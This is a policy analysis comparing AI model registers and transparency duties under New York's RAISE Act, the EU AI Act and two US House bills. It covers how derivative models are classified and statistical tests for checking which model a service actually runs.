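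New York, like California, lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. The developer decides what to redact, and the Act does not require it to get approval first or send the state the unredacted version. An official who doubts a redaction therefore has to ask for the full text.

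I expect redactions to matter less than the Act's use of the word "summaries", because a company can leave details out of a short summary instead of redacting them. A report might state that the company tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, that the model stayed below the company's own threshold and that an outside firm took part. Readers would not learn what the tests were or how the model scored, and the company would have no redactions to explain. The office could argue that such a summary has too little detail to comply, but the Act does not specify how much is enough.

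Other information goes only to officials. In New York, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours, while California allows fifteen days. Examples include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Large developers also send New York regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from the public-records law, even when DIGIT shares them with another agency. Members of the public may report suspected incidents through DIGIT's system but have no right to learn the outcome.

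From January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* calls this a public report, but the New York State Senate text specifies only its required recipients, the governor and certain legislators. Publication seems likely but not guaranteed. If DIGIT's published list has only a handful of names, anonymity will be hard to preserve, and officials may respond by keeping the figures vague.

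### Europe lists models and uses

The EU's AI Act provides for a public list of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. This threshold is a tenth of the one in New York and California, and no revenue test applies.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer (the Act calls it a provider) to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The notification can come during training, months before release. In it, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.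 The developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider.

Under Article 52(6), the Commission must ensure that a list of these models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The article does not specify what information the list must give about each model, so names alone would satisfy it, as would a much fuller table. It also sets no deadline for first publishing the list. It is uncertain whether a list exists. The Commission's web page on the article, which follows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, links to guidelines on the scope of the duties but shows no list of models.

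Even from a bare list of models, the hospital in Albany could learn that officials consider this model among the most capable, which it cannot learn from New York's list. If the model were missing, the hospital would not know why. The model might fall below the threshold, or its developer might have persuaded the Commission that it was harmless enough. It might be too new, or its existence might still be a trade secret. The developer might also have failed to notify the Commission, and Article 52 expressly covers that case by letting the Commission designate models it discovers by other means.

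The list records a model's status but does not create it, so the extra duties, which include testing for systemic risk, reporting serious incidents and securing the weights, apply whether or not the model is listed. When the Commission designates a model, that decision creates the status. A downstream company therefore cannot defend its supplier by pointing out that the model was not listed.

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, whatever their size, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers publish this summary themselves, as in the American states, and give the fuller technical documentation to the authorities on request.

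A separate EU database covers high-risk systems, meaning AI systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit and access to public benefits. Developers register these systems before putting them on the market, and public authorities that use them register too. Under the Act as passed in 2024, public entries in this database must contain much more than Article 52 requires. They include the system's trade name and any other reference needed to trace it, its intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, whether it is on the market or has been recalled, the member states where it is available and, in most areas, the instructions for use. Entries about law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only officials can read.

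The required entry does not have to name the general-purpose model inside the system, although a developer may mention it when describing the components. A hiring tool could switch from one company's model to another's and keep the same trade name and purpose. Someone who found a serious fault in a model could not reliably search the database for every system built on it.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Until those duties apply, empty search results will mostly be due to the delay.

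### Two bills in Congress

Of the bills, the U.S. House's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094, 2026) would give outsiders the most information. Representatives Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs introduced it in March 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, write rules on what developers must disclose about each model. Developers would publish the information in plain language on their own websites, and the FTC would publish substantially similar information in one central place, in a format that software can read.

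The central page would save a lot of work. For example, a hospital group could run a program every night to compare the models in its suppliers' contracts with the FTC's data and flag any change.

The information would also be much more detailed than New York's. The rules would have to cover the sources, size and composition of the training data, and the model's version, release date, past edits, knowledge cutoff, intended purposes and known limits. They would have to cover results on standard tests, including how the model handles risky questions in twelve areas ranging from medicine and biological weapons to elections and lending. They would also have to cover the compute used to train and operate the model, which would let a reader check at least one threshold independently. The FTC would decide which details to publish and which to keep in its own files, so the public entry could be shorter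 than this list.

H.R. 8094 is also stricter about redaction. It allows developers to withhold details to protect security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. It does not list trade secrets, the ground companies would probably use most. If Congress passed this wording, developers would probably fight over how detailed a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data has to be.

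A company would have to comply if its model met any of four conditions: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or high performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, civil rights, public health or similar interests. The last condition, which also covers models that someone could "easily" modify to perform that well, is about as vague as the software patents in the previous section. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the FTC to tell a company that it is covered at least fourteen days before acting against it, though the public would not necessarily hear of the warning.

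Fully open-source models would be exempt. This is reasonable in that many come from volunteers and universities that cannot afford compliance staff, and a project that publishes its code, data and weights has already disclosed more than the FTC would ask for. But readers still have to find and interpret that material, and a standard entry would make this much easier. Anyone can also copy, rename and alter these models, so an official description of the original would be especially useful for identifying copies.

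The number of models the exemption removes depends on how "fully" open-source is defined. Many developers release weights but keep their training data private. A strict definition would not exempt their models, so those that met the download condition would still appear on the FTC's page. A loose definition would make that condition nearly pointless, since most models with 10 million monthly downloads have open weights. The EU does not exempt its most capable models from the systemic-risk duties, even if they are openly released.

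The second bill, Representative Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, is mainly about oversight. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license private organisations to assess the largest developers. The assessors' reports would go to the government through a secure channel, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and referrals. Large developers would publish their frameworks on their own websites, as in New York, and hire an independent auditor every year. The provisions on frameworks and rulemaking do not create a public list of developers or models. They would require the Under Secretary to publish a review of the compute and money thresholds at least every two years. The review would help people follow the rules but would not identify anyone subject to them.

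Its definition of a large developer addresses a gap in New York's. A company would qualify if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This definition would cover a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and had $100 million in revenue, which New York's list would omit.

### The registers side by side

The table compares the official lists with the publication duties that do the same job without one. The two bills are not law.

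| Thing registered | Trigger | Public fields | Effect of being listed | Meaning of not being listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (New York's list) | Frontier model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million, link to New York | Names of developers that have filed; possibly more | The company has met its filing duty | Below a threshold, exempt, no link to New York, late or unlawful |
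| Nothing; reports on frontier models appear on developers' websites (New York, California) | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Release date, languages, uses, general restrictions; risk summaries from large developers | No list exists | A missing report may mean no duty, a breach or a page the reader did not find |
| Models with systemic risk (EU) | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Not specified | None; the duties come from the model's classification | Below the threshold, successfully contested, confidential, too new or not notified |
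| High-risk systems (EU database) | Use in a listed area, once the duties apply | Trade name, purpose, short description, market status, countries | The developer has met a condition for selling the system | Not high-risk, in the closed section, not yet due or unlawful |
| Models (H.R. 8094, FTC page) | Any one of four tests of compute, users, downloads or risky ability | Data, version, purposes, test results and compute, as the FTC decides | The developer has disclosed | Fully open-source, below every test or in breach |
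| Nothing in the framework provisions (FRONTIER Act) | Frontier model, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Safety framework on the developer's website | No list in those provisions | A missing framework may mean no duty or a breach |

Most of the triggers are facts that only the developer knows for certain. Outsiders can estimate training compute, but an estimate that is off by a factor of two can't establish whether a model near the threshold has crossed it. Private companies rarely publish their revenue or spending. Public hubs often show download counts, and companies release user numbers when they want to promote them.

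Registration in the EU's high-risk database depends instead on how a system is used, which the people affected can sometimes see. Once the registration duties apply, a job applicant who learns that an employer used a program to rank candidates will have good reason to think it belongs in the database, and can complain to a regulator if it isn't there. In New York, a customer using a powerful model from an unlisted company has no comparable grounds for complaint, because nothing the customer can see would show that the company had to register.

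## When a changed model counts as a new model

Developers keep training their models after release, and anyone who can download the weights can alter them. A law that requires models or their developers to be registered must therefore define when a changed model counts as new and who must report it. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) compare this to the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. They conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one.

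The existing rules are easiest to compare on a single example. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights but not the training data. Six other companies, none of which has trained a frontier model before, each make something from it and sell it in New York and the EU:

- a fine-tune, which adds 10^24 operations of training;
- a continuation, which adds 3 × 10^26;
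- a distilled model, which is a smaller network trained from scratch on the base model's outputs with 2 × 10^25 operations;
- a compressed copy, which stores the same weights at lower numerical precision and involves no further training;
- a merge, which averages the base model's weights with those of another open model;
- a repackaged model, which has the same weights and different safeguards.

For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If the base model has 2 trillion parameters, its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. The continuation then adds 25 trillion tokens and the fine-tune adds about 83 billion, so even the fine-tune is a large industrial job.

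### Whose computing New York counts

Under section 1420(9) of the RAISE Act, a frontier model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer" applies to "a preceding foundation model". If the base model's own developer made the fine-tune, the total would be 6.01 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold of 10^26. The Act is harder to apply when a different company does the fine-tuning.

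If the Act is read cumulatively, the original training run counts no matter who paid for it, because the Act refers to "a" preceding model, which need not be the developer's own. The company that fine-tuned the model would then have a total of 6.01 × 10^26 operations and would be a frontier developer.

On an own-compute reading, only the company's own computing counts towards its status as a frontier developer. Section 1420(8) in the New York State Senate text defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, "with respect to which the person has used" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The fine-tuning company used 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. The fine-tune might still be a frontier model, but the company selling it would not be a frontier developer and would not have to report on it.

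The own-compute reading seems stronger, because the phrase "the person has used" would add almost nothing if other people's computing also counted. The cumulative reading also leads to odd results. Because the Act's definition of a person includes individuals, a student who fine-tuned the base model on a few hundred examples and shared the result would have to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents within 72 hours. (The student would face little risk in practice, since the attorney general's penalties in section 1427 apply only to large developers.) But under the own-compute reading, a company could add 9 × 10^25 operations of its own to the base model and sell something more powerful than the original without having to disclose anything to the public. DIGIT, the office that runs New York's register, could probably settle the matter by regulation.

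The continuation used 3 × 10^26 operations, so its maker is a frontier developer on either reading. The distilled model probably falls outside the definition on both readings, because it is a new network whose training run did not include the base model's training.

It is doubtful that the compressed copy and the merge count as new models, even on the cumulative reading. Their weights come from a training run far above the threshold, but a frontier developer must have "trained" a model or started to train one. A company that only rounds, averages or repackages existing weights has not done so in the ordinary sense.

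A start-up that made the continuation would have to publish a transparency report but would be too small for New York's register.

A company's duties also depend on whether it has already trained a frontier model. If it has, it must publish a report before it deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the Act does not limit this to the company's own models. Such a company might therefore have to publish a report for the same fine-tune when a newcomer would not.

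### Large developers define "substantially modified"

The Act does not define "substantial modification". Under section 1421(1)(f), each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether one of its models has changed enough to need a new report. One company could use a percentage of the original compute, another a rise in test scores, and a third the judgement of a committee.

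Letting developers decide what counts as a new model has some advantages, since they know their models better than officials do and the state can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. But a developer has a reason to set a high threshold, because each report costs money and invites questions. A vague criterion is also hard to break. The hospital in Albany that uses two suppliers' models could receive a new report from one supplier after a modest update and nothing from the other after a much bigger one. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework at all, so nobody outside those companies would know what criterion they applied.

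### The distillation clause that New York dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendment left out this rule.

An earlier print of the 2025 bill, on the New York State Senate website, defined knowledge distillation as any supervised technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The distilled model in the example fits that definition if its abilities come close to the base model's. It would probably have passed the $5 million cost test too. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the training would take around 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at an assumed rental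 price of $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, $5 million pays for 4.5 × 10^24 operations, and cheaper distillations would have stayed outside the clause.

The clause would have affected rivals less than it might appear. In the earlier print, the duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $22 million distillation would not have qualified. The clause mattered most for frontier developers' own small models, which they often distil from their large ones and sell more cheaply. Under the present Act, such a model needs no transparency report if its own training used fewer than 10^26 operations, even if the model it was distilled from did need one.

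The old definition also had gaps. It covered only a smaller model trained on a larger one, so it would not have covered a network of equal size trained on the base model's outputs. To apply it, officials would also have needed to know what data a company had trained on, which is hard to determine from the finished model.

### Europe's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion for whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose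 fines since August 2026.

A third of 6 × 10^26 is 2 × 10^26. The continuation exceeds this, and the fine-tune is half a percent of it. The company that made the continuation therefore becomes a provider. Because the base model is in the systemic-risk category, the Commission presumes that the new model is too. The company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, but it needs to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

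Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the number of parameters, so using a third of the original training compute means training on a third as much data. In the example, a company becomes a provider when it trains the base model on more than about 16.7 trillion further tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed threshold would have treated the two unequally. It does not explain why the fraction is a third. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* describes companies as becoming providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

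The threshold falls sharply if the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original used. For a model with systemic risk, it is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is sixty times lower than the true figure in the example. A company that adds 10^25 operations would have no duties if the base model's developer published its training compute, but all the duties of a systemic-risk provider if the developer didn't publish it and the company couldn't estimate it. Since neither New York nor California requires developers to publish the figure, the second case could be fairly common.

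Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%. If the base model actually used 7.8 × 10^26 operations and the continuation only 2.1 × 10^26, both reported figures would be acceptable even though the continuation would be below the threshold.

Several companies working in sequence could also each stay below the one-third threshold. If three companies modify the base model one after another and each adds 1.8 × 10^26 operations, together they add 90% of the original compute, but none of them adds a third. The guidelines have no rule for combining their work.

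The Commission treats everything that the base model's own developer does after the large first training run as part of the same model's life, before and after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, points out that the compute threshold for a new model never applies to the original provider. If the base developer continued the training itself, the result would be the same model with updated paperwork. This spares developers from starting again with every update, but a single name on the EU's list could cover several years of quite different versions.

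#### Distilling, merging and repackaging under the EU rules

The distilled model counts in the EU because its own 2 × 10^25 operations exceed the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the "parent" model, but include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, even for samples the developer later discards. A distilled model with a total of 9 × 10^24 would avoid the systemic-risk presumption, although it would still be a general-purpose model with lighter duties.

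The result might change if, instead of starting from scratch, the company trimmed the base model's weights to a smaller size and then trained the remainder on the full model's outputs. This looks more like a modification, and it takes 2 × 10^25 operations, far below a third of the number used to train the original. The company could then argue that it is not a provider, even though its product contains part of the base model. Pacchiardi and colleagues list distillation as one kind of fine-tuning, which gives the argument some support. The Commission could answer that the change in capability is significant regardless of the fraction of compute used.

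The merge is the least certain case. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computing, which suggests that merging doesn't cross the threshold. But the guidelines' method for adding up a model's total compute includes the training behind every set of weights that went into it. If the other open model took more than 2 × 10^26 operations to train and its training counts as part of the modification, the merging company is a provider. The guidelines also don't specify which of the two models is the original, or whether to count shared training once or twice if both descend from the same ancestor.

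The compressed copy and the repackaged model involve no training, so neither makes its seller a provider of a new model. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk category, because it considers them a way of managing a risk that still exists.

A change of purpose can still trigger the EU's separate rules for AI systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, notes that a system designed for ordinary use may become high-risk when someone uses it in a high-risk area. A company that sells the base model's weights inside a hiring tool may therefore have to register the tool. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that this test cannot simply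 be applied to general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose to alter.

#### The reasoning behind the threshold

The Commission justifies the duties on large modifications partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how these modifications will change the model's risks. This suggests that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. The fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's safety training used far less than a third of the model's original compute.

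Their study was one of six that the Joint Research Centre commissioned from outside experts, whose work informed the guidelines. It discusses how to measure change and deliberately leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers. The one-third rule is best understood as a choice about how many companies to regulate, because no published measurement shows that models become different at that point.

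### H.R. 8094 would link a model to its base

The U.S. House bill on foundation model transparency deals with derivatives more directly. A covered company that builds a model on another covered company's model would have to publish a link to the base model's disclosure page, but would report only significant changes, retraining or adaptation. This applies even to models built on another model through an application programming interface, which lets software send requests to a hosted model.

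The link would let the hospital in Albany go from the name of the product it bought to the base model's page, where it could read about the training data and known limits. No other rule in this comparison creates such a path.

However, the duty applies only if both models are covered, and one of the bill's four tests for coverage is again 10^26 training operations. The bill counts computing "used by the entity" for the original run and for the entity's own later changes. If that phrase limits the count to the company's own work, only the continuation passes this test. But the phrase follows the word "including", so it may not limit the count. A covered entity is anyone who provides use of a model that "was trained" with enough compute, which could also describe the sellers of the fine-tune, the compressed copy, the merge and the repackaged model.

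The bill's other tests, on users, downloads and risky ability, could apply to any of the six. The risky-ability test also covers models that someone could easily modify to be risky. Derivatives of a very capable base model will often fit that description, but the FTC would have to decide how to apply the test. Under the bill, a model with technical safeguards can still be a foundation model.

Readers may be unable to trace a derivative model back to a description of its base model. A fully open-source base model is exempt and may have no disclosure page. If the base model's developer is not complying with the rules, the derivative's developer does not have to link to the base model's disclosure and still reports only its own changes.

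### The six results

The table shows whether each maker would have to publish anything or notify anyone about its own version. It assumes the makers are separate companies with no earlier frontier model. The column for H.R. 8094 counts only the maker's own computing.

| Derivative | RAISE Act, own-compute reading | RAISE Act, cumulative reading | EU guidelines | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, 10^24 | No | Yes | No | Only through users, downloads or risky ability |
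| Continuation, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with systemic risk | Yes |
| Distilled model, 2 × 10^25 | No | Probably not | Yes, because of its own compute | Only through users, downloads or risky ability |
| Compressed copy | No | Doubtful | No | Only through users, downloads or risky ability |
| Merge | No | Doubtful | Unclear | Only through users, downloads or risky ability |
| Repackaged model | No | No | No | Only through users, downloads or risky ability |

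Only the continuation is covered in every case. The repackaged model falls outside every rule now in force, however those rules are read, and the compressed copy probably does too. If New York counts only a company's own computing, the fine-tune is also not covered, and the merge may not be either. If Congress passed H.R. 8094, a version with few users would still not be covered unless the FTC decided that its abilities were risky enough or that the base model's compute counted.

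The base model's developer must still report the original model's risks. But a buyer who knows a compressed copy only by its seller's brand name has no way to find that report.

### Compute thresholds and capability tests

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the six studies, lists four advantages of using compute as a legal trigger. More compute has historically gone with more capability. Developers can estimate compute before training. Outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to verify it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, the rules fall on companies that can afford to comply. A company that plans a small fine-tune can work out in a few minutes that the EU's one-third rule does not apply to it.

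Erben and colleagues also find that the connection between training compute and ability has weakened. Newer models gain some of their ability from extra computing when they answer a question, and others learn from model-generated data. They therefore recommend using compute thresholds to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. They add that frequent updates make it harder to tell new models from modified ones. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) objects on different grounds, calling the EU's one-dimensional thresholds a significant departure from the AI Act's original technology-neutral approach.

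Derivatives are also a problem for compute thresholds, because a fine-tune inherits nearly all of its ability from the base model. If the law counts only the fine-tuner's compute, it ignores most of what the product can do. Counting all the compute behind the model does reflect its ability, but puts every trivial edit of a large model over the threshold. No compute figure for a modification avoids both problems. Distillation makes this worse, because the student model can gain abilities from the base model's outputs without inheriting any of its weights or its compute total.

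The alternative is to test what the modified model can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to compare it with the original. One gives each model a score in several broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes four such areas:

- attention and scanning;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
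- quantitative and logical reasoning.

A modification that raises all four scores by 0.3 has a total distance of 1.2, while one that raises a single score by 1.0 and leaves the others unchanged has a distance of only 1.0. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to a measure based only on the largest change, partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a company could not hide a large improvement in a series of small releases.

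The other method compares the two models' answers question by question and corrects for agreement expected by chance. The score is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the observed agreement is 0.85 and the expected agreement is 0.60, the score is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63.

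The two methods can give different results. For example, a modified model might answer every easy and moderate question exactly as before but do much better on the hardest ones. Its answers would have changed little overall, but its capability score would be much higher.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the broad profile for general-purpose models. It makes sense for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but it suits a register of restricted capabilities less well. A fine-tune that made the base model much better at cyberattack might barely change its scores in the four areas, since none of them is about security. A set of questions on cyberattack would be more likely to show the difference, but officials would have to decide in advance which dangers to test for.

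Capability tests have other weaknesses. They require running both models, which costs money and usually happens after training. Scores depend on the harness as well as the weights, as the experiments with GPT-5.4-mini showed, so a legal test would have to fix the harness. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now because benchmarks go out of date quickly and have no settled standard. It asks for an optional capability test in addition to the compute threshold. This would mostly help companies that are over the threshold and can show that little has changed. A company below the threshold with a dangerous fine-tune would have no reason to request the test.

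Capability standards can also change. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission expects the level to rise over time. A model could in principle lose its high-impact status because rival models had improved, even if its own weights stayed the same. A register would then need to show the date of each classification, and users would have to check the classification again before relying on it.

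The EU's combination seems better than either method alone, because who has to notify depends on compute, and evidence of capability can then change the result in either direction. New York's Act gives officials no power to designate a capable model below the threshold. But designation works only when officials know about a model and can tell that it is dangerous, which is unlikely for one compressed copy or fine-tune among thousands.

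Requiring sellers of fine-tuned models to name the base model would do more than lowering the threshold. Sellers know which weights they started from, so they could comply without measuring anything, and buyers could look up the base model's entry. H.R. 8094 comes closest to this but applies the duty only to models that are already covered. Even a universal duty would fail if a seller hid a model's origin, and officials would then need technical evidence of which model it came from.

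## Whether a running model can be matched to its entry

Technical evidence of a model's origin can come from its weight file, the weights themselves, or its answers.

The simplest check on a file is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and two different files practically never produce the same code. If a register listed the hash of a model's weights, anyone with a copy could hash it and compare the codes. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so a developer could publish it even for a secret model.

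But changing one parameter out of 2 trillion produces a completely different hash, and so does saving the same weights in another format. Of the six derivatives in the previous section, only the repackaged model would match the base model's entry, and only if its seller hadn't changed the files. A hospital that uses a model over the internet can't make this check because it never receives the model's files.

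Tests of a model's answers or weights can identify it after it has changed, but they sometimes miss a real relationship between models or report one that doesn't exist.

### Checking a service against the model it claims to run

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service with a reference copy of the model it advertises. The tester sends both of them the same prompts many times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and a single answer shows little. The tester then computes how far apart the two sets of answers are:

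*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(reference, service)

Each *S* is the average similarity between two answers drawn from the sources in brackets. If both sources run the same model, an answer from the service resembles a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and *D* is close to zero. Statisticians call *D* the maximum mean discrepancy.

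Suppose the prompt asks the model to call a coin toss, and similarity is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. The reference copy answers "heads" 8 times out of 10 and the service 3 times out of 10. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The distance is therefore 0.68 + 0.58 − 0.76 = 0.50. *AgentProv* (2026), which audits services by the software tools their models choose to use, gives a shortcut for this all-or-nothing kind of similarity. The distance is the sum of the squared differences in frequency, here 0.5² + 0.5². (Gao and colleagues leave out comparisons of an answer with itself. That lowers the distance to 0.42 but doesn't affect the next step.)

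A distance of 0.50 could still be luck. To find out how easily luck would produce it, the tester mixes all 20 answers together, deals them at random into two new groups of ten and computes the distance again. After repeating this *n* times, the tester counts the number of shuffles, *b*, that gave a distance at least as large as the original:

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

In this example about 69 of 999 shuffles should reach 0.50, so *p* is 70/1,000, or 0.07. Testers commonly require a value below 0.05 to conclude that two sources differ, so ten answers from each are not enough here. With the same frequencies in 20 answers from each, *p* would be about 0.004.

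Real answers are much longer than one word and almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. They tested five Llama and Mistral models that they had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their word choices). They used 25 prompts that asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials.

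The test is also sensitive to fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples and detected the difference more than half the time after only 42 training steps. They could detect fine-tuning even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When they compared 13 models, they could distinguish them every time except within the Llama family, where the test succeeded in about three-quarters of trials.

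In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. All claimed to run Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine providers in the audit, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that they shared no results with any provider before publication.)

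These results describe services as they were two years ago. They also don't show that anyone sold a different model under the Llama name, because a provider can change a model's answers by compressing it or adjusting its settings. The test is too strict for someone consulting a register, since a service that fails might be running either a compressed version of the listed model or an unrelated one.

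### Honest services also differ

Providers set how random the answers are, penalise repetition, add hidden instructions and use different numerical precision, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for these differences when checking whether a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model.

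The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and scores each answer from the service by how improbable its words are according to that copy. A provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the tester corrects for this. The tester then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations above those expected from the copy. The service fails the test if it gives more of these answers than legitimate variations of the model would.

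TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 ordinary endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint failed more than 6.9% of the time. The company then simulated providers that diverted a tenth of their requests to substitute models, using real answers from six such models. With 200 requests per audit, the test detected the diversion at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

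The results depended heavily on which model was substituted. The test detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from another company, nearly every time. For Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release in the same family, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69%, depending on who served the older model and on the request settings. A register that gave those two releases separate entries would be hard to use, because a customer might not be able to tell which one was running.

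The older tests did much worse under these conditions. TokenRhythm adapted Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which ranks each answer from a service among answers from a local copy of the model. With thresholds set to tolerate the same honest variation, neither test detected any of the 10% diversions. TokenRhythm designed the winning test, and a provider that swaps every answer is easier to catch than one that swaps a tenth. Still, the comparison suggests that laboratory detection rates can be far too optimistic. The new test's false-alarm rate also applies only to ordinary endpoints. TokenRhythm analysed ten others separately because they compressed the model heavily, added their own instructions or ignored the requested settings.

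All these tests require a trustworthy copy of the advertised model. Anyone can download Qwen or Gemma, and one *API-TAIL* audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it authorises has the weights to compare against.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A fine-tuned version of a listed model should differ from the original, so a test for identical answers will not settle where it came from. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a suspect model was derived from a possible parent by sending short random prompts to both and counting how often they produce the same next token.

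Unrelated models also agree some of the time. The tester therefore also compares the suspect with control models known not to be its parent, and reports descent from the listed model only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more than with every control. If a suspect agrees with the listed model on 45% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%, the gap is far too large to be chance, but a gap between 31% and 30% could be chance.

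Researchers tested a method for detecting whether one model was derived from another, using two collections totaling more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real relationships. The true parent was the closest match for 93% of the derivatives in one collection and 89% in the other.

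With more prompts, the test found more relationships but also reported more false ones. In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of relationships found from 56% to 77%, while the share of reports that were correct fell from 95% to 92%. With more data, even weak similarities become statistically significant, and some of these have nothing to do with descent. For example, two medical models can agree often because both learned medicine.

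The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, only 55% of reported relationships were real in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models. An authority trying to identify the model inside a hospital's triage service would need other medical models as controls.

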